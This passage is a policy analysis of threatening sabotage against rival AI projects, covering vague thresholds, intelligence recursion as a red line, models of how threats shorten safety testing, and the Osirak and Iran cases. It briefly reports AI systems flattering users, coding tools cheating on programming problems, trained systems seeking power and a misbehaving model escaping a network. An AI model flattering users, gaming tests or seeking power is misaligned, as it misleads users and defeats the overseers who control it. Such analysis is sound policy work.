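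If AI models let a state turn new software flaws into working attacks in days, it loses less by revealing one of those attacks. Washington could shut down a Chinese data centre as a demonstration, let Beijing repair the flaw, and have another attack ready the following week. That would make a cyber threat much easier to prove. But Chinese engineers would have similar models to help them find and repair flaws. If repairs also became faster, each secret flaw would stay usable for less time, and the pressure to use it at once would grow. The outcome depends on whether attacks or repairs speed up more, and a leading AI laboratory is likely to be among the quickest to repair its own systems.

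Attribution will probably become harder. Investigators look for clues in the language and style of malicious code, and those clues will be less useful if attackers in many countries use similar models to write it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could make confident attribution impossible, through hard-to-trace attacks or disinformation about who was responsible. Capable models also increase the number of plausible suspects, which in Baliga and colleagues' terms gives an attacker more states to hide behind. AI could also help victims detect attacks, but the example of Iran shows that better detection can weaken deterrence if victims still can't tell whom to blame.

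Speed could also leave a rival no time to decide whether to comply. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that AI-assisted hostile acts below the level of open fighting could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps in between. If American AI agents broke into thirty Chinese sites in one afternoon, and Chinese agents responded the same evening, neither government would have had a chance to comply with any demand. Washington could slow its own agents by requiring a person to approve each step, but it would then give up the speed that made them useful, and it couldn't make Beijing do the same.

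## Leaving the threshold for action unclear

A rival can comply with a threat only if it knows what it must not do. When the United States warns China against attacking Taiwan, both governments know what an invasion would look like, but Washington deliberately leaves unclear whether American forces would fight. A threat against an AI project can leave the prohibited act itself unclear. If Washington said only that it would not tolerate "destabilizing" AI projects, Chinese leaders would have to guess how capable a model could become before the United States acted.

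### Not knowing the line and not knowing the response

Schelling's threat requires uncertainty about what happens after the rival crosses the threshold, but the threshold itself can be clear. For example, Washington could announce that it will put its forces on alert on the day a Chinese laboratory begins an intelligence recursion, and neither government would know how the alert would end.

Hiding the threshold doesn't create that kind of risk. Suppose the American president has secretly decided to bomb Chinese data centres once Chinese models reach a certain level. The threat is as hard to believe as any other promise to attack, and Chinese leaders also have to guess its terms. It may even be harder to believe, because the president can quietly move a secret threshold without losing face, as he would if he ignored a violation of a public one.

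A rival's uncertainty about the threshold works like chance only if the threatener doesn't know the threshold either. If the decision to strike would depend on which advisers were in the room and what the newspapers had said that week, neither government could predict it.

The theory behind American policy on Taiwan gives little support to vague AI thresholds, because its ambiguity is about whether the United States would fight, and everyone knows which act would call for a response. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models a great power deciding whether to protect a smaller partner. If it stays neutral, its rival attacks, and if it promises protection, the partner spends less on its own defence. The best deterrent in the model is an ambiguous commitment, under which China behaves as if the Americans would fight and Taiwan behaves as if they would not.

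### The case for a vague threshold

Hendrycks and Khoja defend vagueness by pointing to the American threat of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. The threat doesn't specify how destructive the attack would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, and they conclude that no rival wants to find out where the threshold is. They also point to the law, where undefined words such as "reasonable" constrain people well enough. Tax law mostly avoids such words, and they consider it unusually fragile, presumably because people can see exactly how to get around a precise rule. Similarly, a rival that knew the precise limit on its AI work could go right up to it.

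They accept some vagueness, but think a threat to act against "AGI" would be too vague to shape anyone's expectations. They want governments to start with loosely defined thresholds and clarify them in continuing talks. If talks fail, the first mild acts of sabotage would show that the rival had gone too far. Delaney likewise thinks China could reveal its limits by starting with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage. This could work for open attacks, but a victim that mistakes malware for a hardware fault learns nothing about the attacker's threshold.

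Delaney's own example is European airspace, where nobody can say exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. He thinks the possibility of being shot down still restrains Russia, which would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would ever respond.

Events in that airspace make the example less reassuring. In autumn 2025 the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, described almost daily incidents in late September and early October over Poland, Romania, the Baltic states and the Nordic countries, though investigators had not traced all of them to Russia. CEPA's experts warned that NATO had to set and enforce clear red lines or risk the collapse of its deterrent. Ivasiv (2026), in *Managing the Skies*, calls the alliance's practice "managed ambiguity". NATO countries intercept the aircraft, protest, and classify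 the violation as a mere incident. This avoids escalation, but it also keeps most violations below the level the alliance would treat as a crisis.

In both examples, vagueness about the threshold may have helped to prevent the worst acts while smaller ones continued. Even this is uncertain, because a rival has other reasons not to black out the United States. The smaller acts matter more in AI because many modest improvements to a model might together produce superintelligence, whereas even a hundred drone flights over Poland do not amount to an invasion.

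### What vagueness gains and what it costs

A simple example shows what a threatener gets by keeping its line unclear. Suppose the rival's AI has a capability level between 0 and 1, where 1 is a completed superintelligence. The rival gains *g* times the level it reaches, so it gets 0.6*g* if it stops at 0.6 and *g* if it finishes. If it crosses the threatener's line, it loses *c*, which includes both the damage from sabotage and the danger of war.

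Suppose first that the rival knows the line is at 0.6. It can stop there and keep 0.6*g*, or it can ignore the threat, finish the project and end up with *g* − *c*. It stops if

0.6*g* ≥ *g* − *c*,

which means that *c* must be at least 0.4*g*.

Now suppose the rival thinks the line is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. It can safely go to 0.4. Each further step of 0.1 brings it 0.1*g* but adds a one-in-four chance of having crossed the line, which costs it *c*/4 on average. Edging forward is therefore a bad bet if *c* is more than 0.4*g*. But the rival can also stop worrying about where the line is, accept the cost and finish the project. It will be content to stay at 0.4 only if

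0.4*g* ≥ *g* − *c*,

so *c* must be at least 0.6*g*.

| Cost to the rival of crossing | If it knows the line is at 0.6 | If the line could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.4*g* | It finishes the project | It finishes the project |
| Between 0.4*g* and 0.6*g* | It stops at 0.6 | It finishes the project |
| More than 0.6*g* | It stops at 0.6 | It stops at 0.4 |

A vague line stops the rival earlier, but only if the threat is 50% heavier. In the middle row, vagueness does harm, because the same threat would have held the rival at 0.6 if the threatener had said where the line was.

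The penalty for crossing the line can be a risk of war. A rival might, for example, gain 10 from a finished project and lose 90 in a nuclear war. A known line at 0.6 deters this rival if crossing brings at least a 4% risk of war, while the vague line requires at least a 6% risk. A government willing to run at most a 5% risk could therefore deter the rival only if it published the line.

The threatener could get its rival to stop just as early, with the same downsides, by announcing a line at 0.4. Vagueness is useful mainly to a government that would not fight over a model at 0.4 but wants its rival to worry that it might. This is partly a bluff, and it works only as long as the rival takes the low end of the range seriously.

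The example also assumes that each step up the scale is worth the same. If most of the benefit comes near the top, as the fear of dominance implies, stopping at either level means giving up most of it. For instance, if the rival's gain rises with the cube of the level, the known line needs a threat worth 78% of *g* and the vague one about 94%.

### Advancing in small steps

A rival might also cross a line so gradually that the threatener never finds the right moment to respond. MIRI calls this "salami slicing", a tactic familiar from the disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan. MIRI expects AI to suit the tactic well because the help that models give AI researchers will grow smoothly. In Delaney's example, American companies would slowly add computing capacity and enlarge their training runs, with no single step large enough to prompt China to intervene.

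Suppose that a rival's progress is measured from 0 to 1, and that the threatener would lose 30 units if the rival reached 1, with the loss spread evenly along the way. A strike would carry a 3% risk of a war in which the threatener would lose 90, so the expected loss from striking is 2.7. If the rival advances by 0.02, the threatener loses only 0.6, which is too little to justify a strike. Only a single advance of more than 0.09 would justify one, so the rival could go from 0 to 1 in fifty equal steps without ever giving the threatener sufficient reason to attack.

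A government that looked ahead would also count the later steps that a strike might prevent. But it would have to convince allies and voters that this small step justified an attack when the last twenty had not. A clear public line makes this easier than a vague one, because the government can point to the crossing as a sign of what the rival will do next.

Governments that try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons face the same difficulty. They can draw a line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. Altman and Miller found almost no academic work on the trade-offs between these lines. They examine which weakness in each line lets a state advance its programme while limiting the punishment. JINSA, an American security think tank, argued in August 2024 for a "firm but not overly precise" line against Iran, but only if Washington could back it with a clear record of military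 action against Iranian provocations. No government is publicly known to have such a record against AI projects, so a vague AI threshold would lack the backing JINSA considers essential.

### Whether anyone could see the line

David Abecassis's analysis for MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the line the rival is told not to cross. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, and the threatener must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The other four require the threatener to have believable means and believable will, the penalty to outweigh the gain, and the rival to respond to incentives. Abecassis thinks MAIM fails most on the first three.

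One difficulty is that AI models improve in many ways at once. A company that trains a better programming model will probably also get a better AI researcher, even if it didn't intend to. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be even at a narrow task such as finding software flaws. They can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training, for example by giving it better tools, so a test that puts it well below the threshold in March may be out of date by June. A foreign government has to judge all this through spies, who must interpret what the developers themselves only partly understand. MAIM's supporters hope that threats will lead to inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because the government making the threat would need the inspections to know when to carry it out.

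Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that governments may be watching the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres and estimate computing power, but progress may come from new algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models and needed far less infrastructure. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

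Arnold expects the work to be spread across many sites, which makes it harder to follow. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, and there are more in allied European countries. Chinese spies probably have an easier task than American ones, because American laboratories have weak security and Chinese firms work closely with a state that can watch its own citizens. Many Chinese companies publish their models, which gives Americans some view of what the companies had achieved when they finished those models, but little of what they are training now.

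### Acting on false intelligence

Poor information can lead a government to miss a real breakthrough or to attack over an imaginary one. In Arnold's example of the second error, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States then carries out its sabotage plans, and China retaliates.

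Such errors also weaken the threat before anyone attacks, because they reduce what the rival gains by complying. Let *d* be the chance that the threatener attacks if the rival crosses the line, and *f* the chance that it attacks by mistake when the rival has stayed below. With a known line at 0.6, the rival stops if

0.6*g* − *f* × *c* ≥ *g* − *d* × *c*,

which requires

*c* ≥ 0.4*g* / (*d* − *f*).

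With perfect intelligence, the threatened harm to the rival has to be 0.4*g*, as before. If the threatener catches 90% of violations and mistakenly attacks a compliant rival 10% of the time, the harm has to be 0.5*g*. If it catches 70% and makes that mistake 30% of the time, the harm has to be *g*, the whole value of the project. If an attack is equally likely whether the rival violates or complies, no threat can work, however severe, because the rival gains nothing by holding back.

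MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, where a foreign government can see more. This would mean stopping advanced AI altogether instead of policing its last stages, and MIRI accepts that it would delay some of the benefits. In the example, a perfectly visible line at 0.2 needs a threat worth 0.8*g*, because the rival has to give up more. That is larger than the 0.5*g* needed at 0.6 with good intelligence but smaller than the *g* needed with poor intelligence. An early line therefore needs a smaller threat only if governments are bad at seeing the later one. DeepSeek's success also complicates this choice, because a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable models each time someone found a better algorithm.

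An unclear threshold makes mistakes harder to repair. If Washington had published its threshold and then bombed a data centre that was well below it, Beijing would know the strike was a mistake, and Washington could admit it. If the threshold was secret, Beijing couldn't tell a mistake from a stricter limit than it had expected. It might decide that no level of AI development was safe from attack, and then it would have no reason to restrain itself.

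Arnold also expects governments to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced. Once two rival governments stopped believing each other's reports of slow progress, each might suspect that the other was close to superintelligence and was expecting an attack. Each would then have a motive to attack first.

### Intelligence recursion as the threshold

Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as a threshold clear enough to use. They argue that if a rival state began one on a huge scale, other states would clearly be justified in disrupting it. An intelligence recursion is much more definite than "AGI", and it is an activity that a government could order a company to stop.

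The main weakness of recursion as a threshold is that it comes so late. MIRI says that waiting until systems are capable of recursion means reacting at the last possible moment, and thinks the process might move too quickly for anyone to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, a range Delaney also finds likely. Even then, the threatener has to notice the recursion, confirm it, issue a demand and wait for a reply. If the whole process took six months and confirmation took three, the threatener would have only three months left and would have to raise the risk of war steeply.

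Delaney calls recursion a fuzzy and continuous line, and the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose during 2026, which supports his view. A government that wanted to act on such a figure would have to decide whether the line was at 50%, 90% or 100%, and it would be relying on a figure produced by the company it wants to restrain.

A line at 100% would be easy to avoid. Suppose that people keep 5% of the research work and AI systems do the other 95% a hundred times faster than people could. If the tasks have to follow one another, the whole project runs at

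1 / (0.05 + 0.95/100) ≈ 17

times its old speed. It would not be a recursion under the strict definition, because people would still take part, but a rival would have nearly as much to fear from it. OpenAI's planned automated researcher, which is supposed to work under human supervision, would also fall outside the definition. This line therefore fails MIRI's first condition, since a state might get most of the way to superintelligence without crossing it.

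From outside, a data centre running AI researchers may look much like one answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even if recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, the monitoring states set up for it could help them enforce earlier lines. That is reasonable, but it means recursion is more a description of what governments fear than a point they could safely wait for before acting.

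### When the rival hides how far it has got

The state with the project can also create ambiguity by concealing its progress. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) shows that this sometimes benefits both sides. In its model, a small power decides whether to invest in a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to let inspectors reveal the result. A big power decides whether to attack. It may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist that would attack an unarmed state but usually not an armed one.

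If everyone can see what the small power has, it always tries to arm, because being visibly unarmed invites the opportunist to attack. If it can keep its weapons secret, doubt gives it some protection even when it has none, so it may save its money. Under full secrecy, a normal small power arms only if it thinks the chance of an attack is greater than

*k* / (*σ* × *γ*),

where *k* is the cost of the programme, *σ* its chance of success, and *γ* the value of the weapons if an attack comes. If the programme costs 10, succeeds half the time and yields weapons worth 40 in a war, the small power arms only if it expects an attack with a probability above 50%.

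Baliga and Sjöström find that when arming is moderately expensive, every type of big power can be better off not knowing whether the small power has armed. When arming is cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and some opportunistic big powers would rather know. When arming is very expensive, the small power wouldn't arm even if the big power could see its weapons, so the big power gains nothing from the uncertainty.

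"Deterrence by doubt" also leads to mistakes, since some opportunists attack a state that turns out to be armed. It can fail in other ways too. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, citing weapons it never found.

Baliga and Sjöström left programmes with several stages, the case closest to AI, for later work. They suggest that a state that has completed only some of the stages may be vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack, while one that has finished may be fairly safe. Secrecy about an AI project would therefore protect it if rivals thought it might already be complete, and endanger it if they thought it was nearly complete. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models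 a country facing one adversary that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack pre-emptively if it seemed to be growing strong. Whether the country should stay ambiguous about its strength depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

### A long period in which nobody knows

In her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous than its arrival. In this "pre-AGI zone", governments don't know their rivals' capabilities, intentions or red lines, so they assume the worst. She compares it to the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster development could be safer if governments could watch it happen. AGI might then help leaders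 foresee how a rival would interpret their actions.

Kreps's argument about time is strong. Suppose each month of uncertainty carries a 1% chance that one side attacks over a misunderstood threshold. The chance of at least one such attack is then about 84% over fifteen years, the shortest wait for full AGI that she assumes, and about 30% over three years.

But the monthly danger might not stay at 1%. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that the speed of change will itself make international crises likely. If a faster race raised the monthly danger to 5%, the total over three years would again be about 84%, and hurrying would have gained nothing. We can't settle this from the early Cold War, because both superpowers were also arming very quickly then.

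Kreps also assumes that governments and rival companies can see test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. Arnold doubts that governments can see enough. If they could, a slow race would be less uncertain as well, so the benefit Kreps expects may come more from openness than from speed.

She puts full AGI fifteen to thirty years away, which looks long given the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, a government that still had no clear threshold in December 2026 would have about a year to choose one and make its rival understand it.

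## How the threat of sabotage affects a rival's speed and safety work

A threat that fails to stop an AI project can still change how its developers work. If Chinese engineers believe that American malware or missiles may end their project at any time, they might spend more on protection and move more slowly. Or they might hurry to finish first, hide what they are doing and skip tests that would have caught a dangerous fault. An accident caused by skipped tests could harm Americans too, so Washington has its own reason to care how Beijing reacts.

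### How a threat can slow a project or hurry it

Protecting a project from sabotage requires money and staff. The introduction to Kreps and colleagues lists the defences that Karl Mueller discusses, including hardening buildings, concealing sites and making projects more resilient. Suppose a laboratory has 80 engineers improving its model and 20 working on safety, and needs 15 of them to guard against sabotage. Moving all 15 from the first group would slow its progress by nearly a fifth. The laboratory could avoid that delay by taking them from the safety team, but only five people would then be left working on safety.

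Some protections against sabotage also improve safety. Disconnecting training computers from the internet makes it harder for foreign hackers to get in and for a misbehaving model to get out. Concealment reduces safety, because a laboratory that scatters its work among secret sites will probably show it to fewer outside testers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe in *Against racing to AGI* that a race already encourages secrecy, since laboratories don't want competitors to copy their ideas. Fear of sabotage would give laboratories another reason to keep their work secret.

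A slower project leaves more time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before stronger ones replace it. By the same reasoning, a threat that halved the speed would give them twice as long. A threatened developer might also let inspectors in if it thought this would make an attack less likely.

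However, a developer that expects an attack gains by finishing before it comes. An opinion article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. The article warns that a state could launch an unfinished, unsafe system just to beat its rival. A threat of sabotage could create similar pressure even for a developer with no close competitor.

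Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states in a long standoff would want AI systems that favour their own side and keep rivals in check. Training systems to do this could encourage them to seek power, which would make them harder to control. But states would train their systems to serve national interests anyway, so the extra danger may be small. The two philosophers conclude that it is unclear whether deterrence would raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI.

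### How long a threatened developer would keep testing

A simple model shows how fear of sabotage can shorten safety work. It is an illustration with invented numbers. A laboratory has a working system and can release it at once, with a 40% chance of an AI accident, or spend *s* months on safety work first. Each month of work removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so the accident risk after *s* months is

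*a* = 0.4 × exp(−*s*/*k*).

With *k* set at 6, six months of work reduce the risk from 40% to about 15%. Meanwhile sabotage may end the project, at a monthly rate *h*. The chance that the project survives for *s* months is exp(−*hs*), and the model assumes that sabotage comes too late once the system is out. The laboratory's chance of success is therefore

exp(−*hs*) × (1 − *a*).

A little more testing lowers the accident risk at a rate of *a*/*k* a month, but it also costs the laboratory *h* × (1 − *a*) a month in lost chances of success. A laboratory that wants the best chance of success stops testing when these are equal, which happens when

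*a* = *hk* / (1 + *hk*).

| Monthly rate of sabotage | Months of safety work | Accident risk on release | Project succeeds | Sabotage ends it | It ends in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 6% | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| 2% | 8 | 11% | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| 5% | 3 | 23% | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 38% | 60% | 4% | 36% |

When the monthly rate of sabotage rises from 1% to 5%, the project's chance of success falls by 19 percentage points, about 15 from AI accidents and four from sabotage. At 10% a month, the laboratory releases its system in under two weeks, so the saboteur rarely gets a chance to act. Above about 11%, the laboratory does no safety work.

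The laboratory responds to the rate of sabotage it expects, so Washington could cause all of this hurry with a threat it never carried out.

With no threat, the laboratory in this model would keep testing forever. Real companies have competitors that may finish first, and this risk affects the calculation in the same way as the risk of sabotage, so the two monthly rates are added together. If the risk from competition is already 5% a month, adding a 1% risk of sabotage shortens the laboratory's safety work from 3.3 months to 2.5.

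Threats that also restrain the competitor could have the opposite effect. Suppose they reduce the danger from competition from 5% a month to 1%, but add a 2% danger of sabotage. The total falls to 3%, and the laboratory now tests for almost six months. This is the best case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and it requires threats to reduce the danger from competitors by more than the danger of sabotage they add.

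In the model, an accident is also no worse for the laboratory than a successful act of sabotage. If the laboratory instead thinks an accident would be as bad as success would be good, it will accept only half as much risk. At a 5% rate of sabotage, it would then release at an accident risk of about 12%, after more than seven months of work. Leaders who dread an accident will test for longer, but a greater threat of sabotage still shortens their testing.

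Sabotage that only delays a project could improve its safety. If an attack destroyed a laboratory's chips and the researchers spent the six-month delay on safety work, an accident risk of 23% would fall to about 8%. But safety researchers need chips too, and managers trying to catch up might not give them any.

A threat that applies only above a certain threshold would change when the laboratory tests its systems. The laboratory could work slowly below the threshold, then rush to finish once it had crossed it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that researchers often can't tell whether what they learn from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones, so early testing may not replace the testing that the laboratory skips later.

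### When the threat falls only on projects that cut corners

The result can reverse if the threatener attacks only projects that skip safety work or refuse inspection. Suppose Washington promises to leave alone any project that does twelve months of safety work under inspection, while every other project faces a 5% chance of sabotage each month. A laboratory that refuses will again do best by testing for about three months, and it will succeed 65% of the time. A laboratory that complies will succeed about 95% of the time if Washington keeps its promise. The threat then cuts the accident risk from 23% to about 5%.

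Washington might sometimes attack a complying project by mistake. In this example, complying is still the better choice if the rate of such attacks is below about 3% a month.

Competition makes it harder for a threat of sabotage to persuade a laboratory to test for longer. If a competitor has a 5% chance each month of finishing first, a laboratory has a 52% chance of success if it tests for twelve months and 65% if it releases after three. The longer wait is worthwhile only if the threatened sabotage has more than a 20% chance of stopping an early release. A smaller chance is enough if the threat also holds back the competitor.

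Miles Brundage proposes something similar in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He wants states to agree on safety and security standards and enforce them, mainly by cutting off violators' access to chips or restricting their trade. In extreme cases, such as a project that removes human oversight from AI systems doing high-risk research, a coalition of complying states would threaten military action. Brundage acknowledges that this may look much like the pre-emptive war he fears. But he argues that the coalition would be responding to a breach of well-defined standards, whereas states may resort to pre-emptive war partly because they have no such standards.

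A conditional threat of this kind suits a government that fears an AI accident much better than one that fears its rival's success. A carefully tested Chinese superintelligence could give Beijing more power than a faulty one, so if Washington mainly feared Chinese dominance, Beijing would have good reason to doubt that twelve months of safety work would protect its project.

### What published models of the race add

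In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gains *A* and the other gains *B*. If only one of them accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the shared danger of catastrophe.

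A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, each country will accelerate whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If the gain is less than *c*, both can safely stay at the baseline pace, but each will still accelerate if it expects the other to.

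The model contains no sabotage, but one can add it. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is a quarter and *c* is 15. Accelerating alone then brings a country an extra prize of 20 and a loss of 15, so both countries race. If a threat adds an average loss of 10 for any country that accelerates, racing alone leaves a country worse off, and mutual restraint becomes stable. If the average added loss is more than 20, each country does better at the baseline pace even if the other races.

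Sabotage doesn't change the incentive to race if it lowers the payoffs of fast and slow projects equally. If a slow project loses more because saboteurs have longer to reach it, the threat encourages racing. For example, if sabotage lowers a slow project's payoff by 8 and a fast one's by 2, the reward for accelerating rises from 20 to 26. Two countries facing a shared danger of 22 would then race, whereas without the threat they would have held back.

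In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let *p* be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. Let *C* be what a country earns in the meantime if both keep to the baseline pace, and *F* what it earns by accelerating alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

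With the first set of numbers and no sabotage, (1 − *p*)/*p* is multiplied by 5. The baseline pace has to yield only about 0.3 more per round than accelerating if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, but 5 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when AGI seems close, which is also when a government would be most likely to threaten sabotage.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments have the same information and agree about the risks. They also assume that faster development is always more dangerous, so their model can't show whether a threatened country would cut its safety work.

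In Philip Root's RAND paper on mutual sabotage, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, sabotage is one of the choices open to two countries. Root finds that "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes each strengthen the incentive to compete and make the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation can appear once Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI and systems that pursue the wrong goals. On this account, fear of the technology itself could restrain the two countries.

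Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a more hopeful view by changing the values of two outcomes. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing assume. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does, so it should race whatever its rival does. They lower the value of a two-sided race to 1 because of its catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. If its rival holds back, a country then gains nothing by racing, and even a small threat against racers would make restraint the better choice.

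A country threatened with sabotage would still race against a rival that was racing, unless the threat lowered its payoff by more than 1. Nobody can say how much sabotage that would take, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their payoff numbers only to rank outcomes by a country's preference.

### Iraq after the attack on Osirak

Attacks on nuclear programmes provide some evidence about speed and secrecy. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor in Iraq. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme where it had none before, but also forced its scientists to take a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years after the attack Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a nuclear weapon.

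Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* says Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site. The article uses the case to illustrate what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a state attacks successfully but becomes less secure in the long run.

Nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked the Osirak reactor. Iraq was already at war with Iran, which gave it another reason to want nuclear weapons. The 1991 Gulf War later interrupted the programme, so the attack never had to prevent an Iraqi bomb by itself.

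In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack on a nuclear programme depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. A state that has mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel can rebuild faster and has influential people who want it to, so an attack may make it speed up. An attack on a programme between these stages could have either effect. She offers this as a hypothesis, and by her count there have been only about three narrowly targeted attacks on nuclear infrastructure, in Norway during the Second World War, in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

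If the hypothesis holds for AI, an attack on the United States or China would probably make the country attacked more determined, since both have the engineers, money and political support to rebuild. But Osirak is weaker evidence about AI in one respect, because the attack gave Iraq a goal it had not been pursuing, while leading AI companies are already trying to build superintelligence. The closest parallel would be a government that had left AI to private companies and took charge of the work after an attack.

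### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. They clearly set the programme back, but officials have disagreed about how far. Croucher (2026), in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, reports that a leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months. The defence secretary spoke of years, and the Pentagon's spokesman later gave an estimate of one to two years.

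The effect on secrecy is much clearer. Since the attacks, Iran has not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, into any of the bombed facilities or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who think Iran may still have enough of it to make up to ten bombs after further processing.

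Israel and the United States believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain. According to Croucher, its halls lie at least 100 metres underground, while the heaviest American bunker-busting bomb reportedly reaches about 60 metres. Analysts who have watched the mountain by satellite for six years can neither confirm nor rule out that the centrifuges are there. The two countries now know less about what remains of Iran's nuclear programme than inspectors knew about the programme before the two countries attacked it.

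The evidence about Iran's intentions is harder to interpret. Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the new supreme leader is far more interested in nuclear weapons than his father was. But much of that intelligence dates from before the war that began in February 2026, so it can't show that the war changed his mind. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's case for building a weapon may be getting stronger.

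Military pressure helped get Iran to sign a memorandum with the United States in which it reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. Both sides have since violated the memorandum, and inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites.

Iran's experience also undermines threats that spare inspected projects. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing started that day, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Osirak was under international monitoring when Israel destroyed it. Many of the targeted programmes in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were also under such monitoring.

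Iran has cited security concerns in refusing the IAEA access to its sites, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). A Chinese laboratory might well share this worry, since a foreign inspector's report would show an attacker which building to hit. The laboratory would want strong evidence that inspection would protect it.

An AI developer would struggle to hide a large training run the way Iran may have hidden its centrifuges, because large data centres are hard to bury. But a trained model, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied and sent to another site within hours. An attacker that struck a rival's AI sites might therefore still see new training but lose track of the models the rival had already built.

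Both nuclear cases concern states that had no nuclear weapons and suffered actual attacks. A nuclear-armed state that was only threatened might feel safe enough to continue its work openly. The cases also have no real equivalent of AI safety work, because rushing to enrich uranium doesn't make it more likely to escape the engineers' control.

### Testing and pauses under pressure

The closest evidence about safety work comes from competition between AI companies, which Brundage thinks is already leading them to cut corners. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. By 2025, companies were reporting outside tests that lasted a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months.

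Companies may have needed less time because they had become better at testing. Brundage accepts this as part of the explanation, but he argues that better testing should also have led them to fix more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding tools cheated on programming problems.

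This supports the idea that fear of losing time shortens testing. But companies have to release a model to win customers. A laboratory that feared sabotage might finish its system just as hastily and then keep it secret, so the public wouldn't find its faults either.

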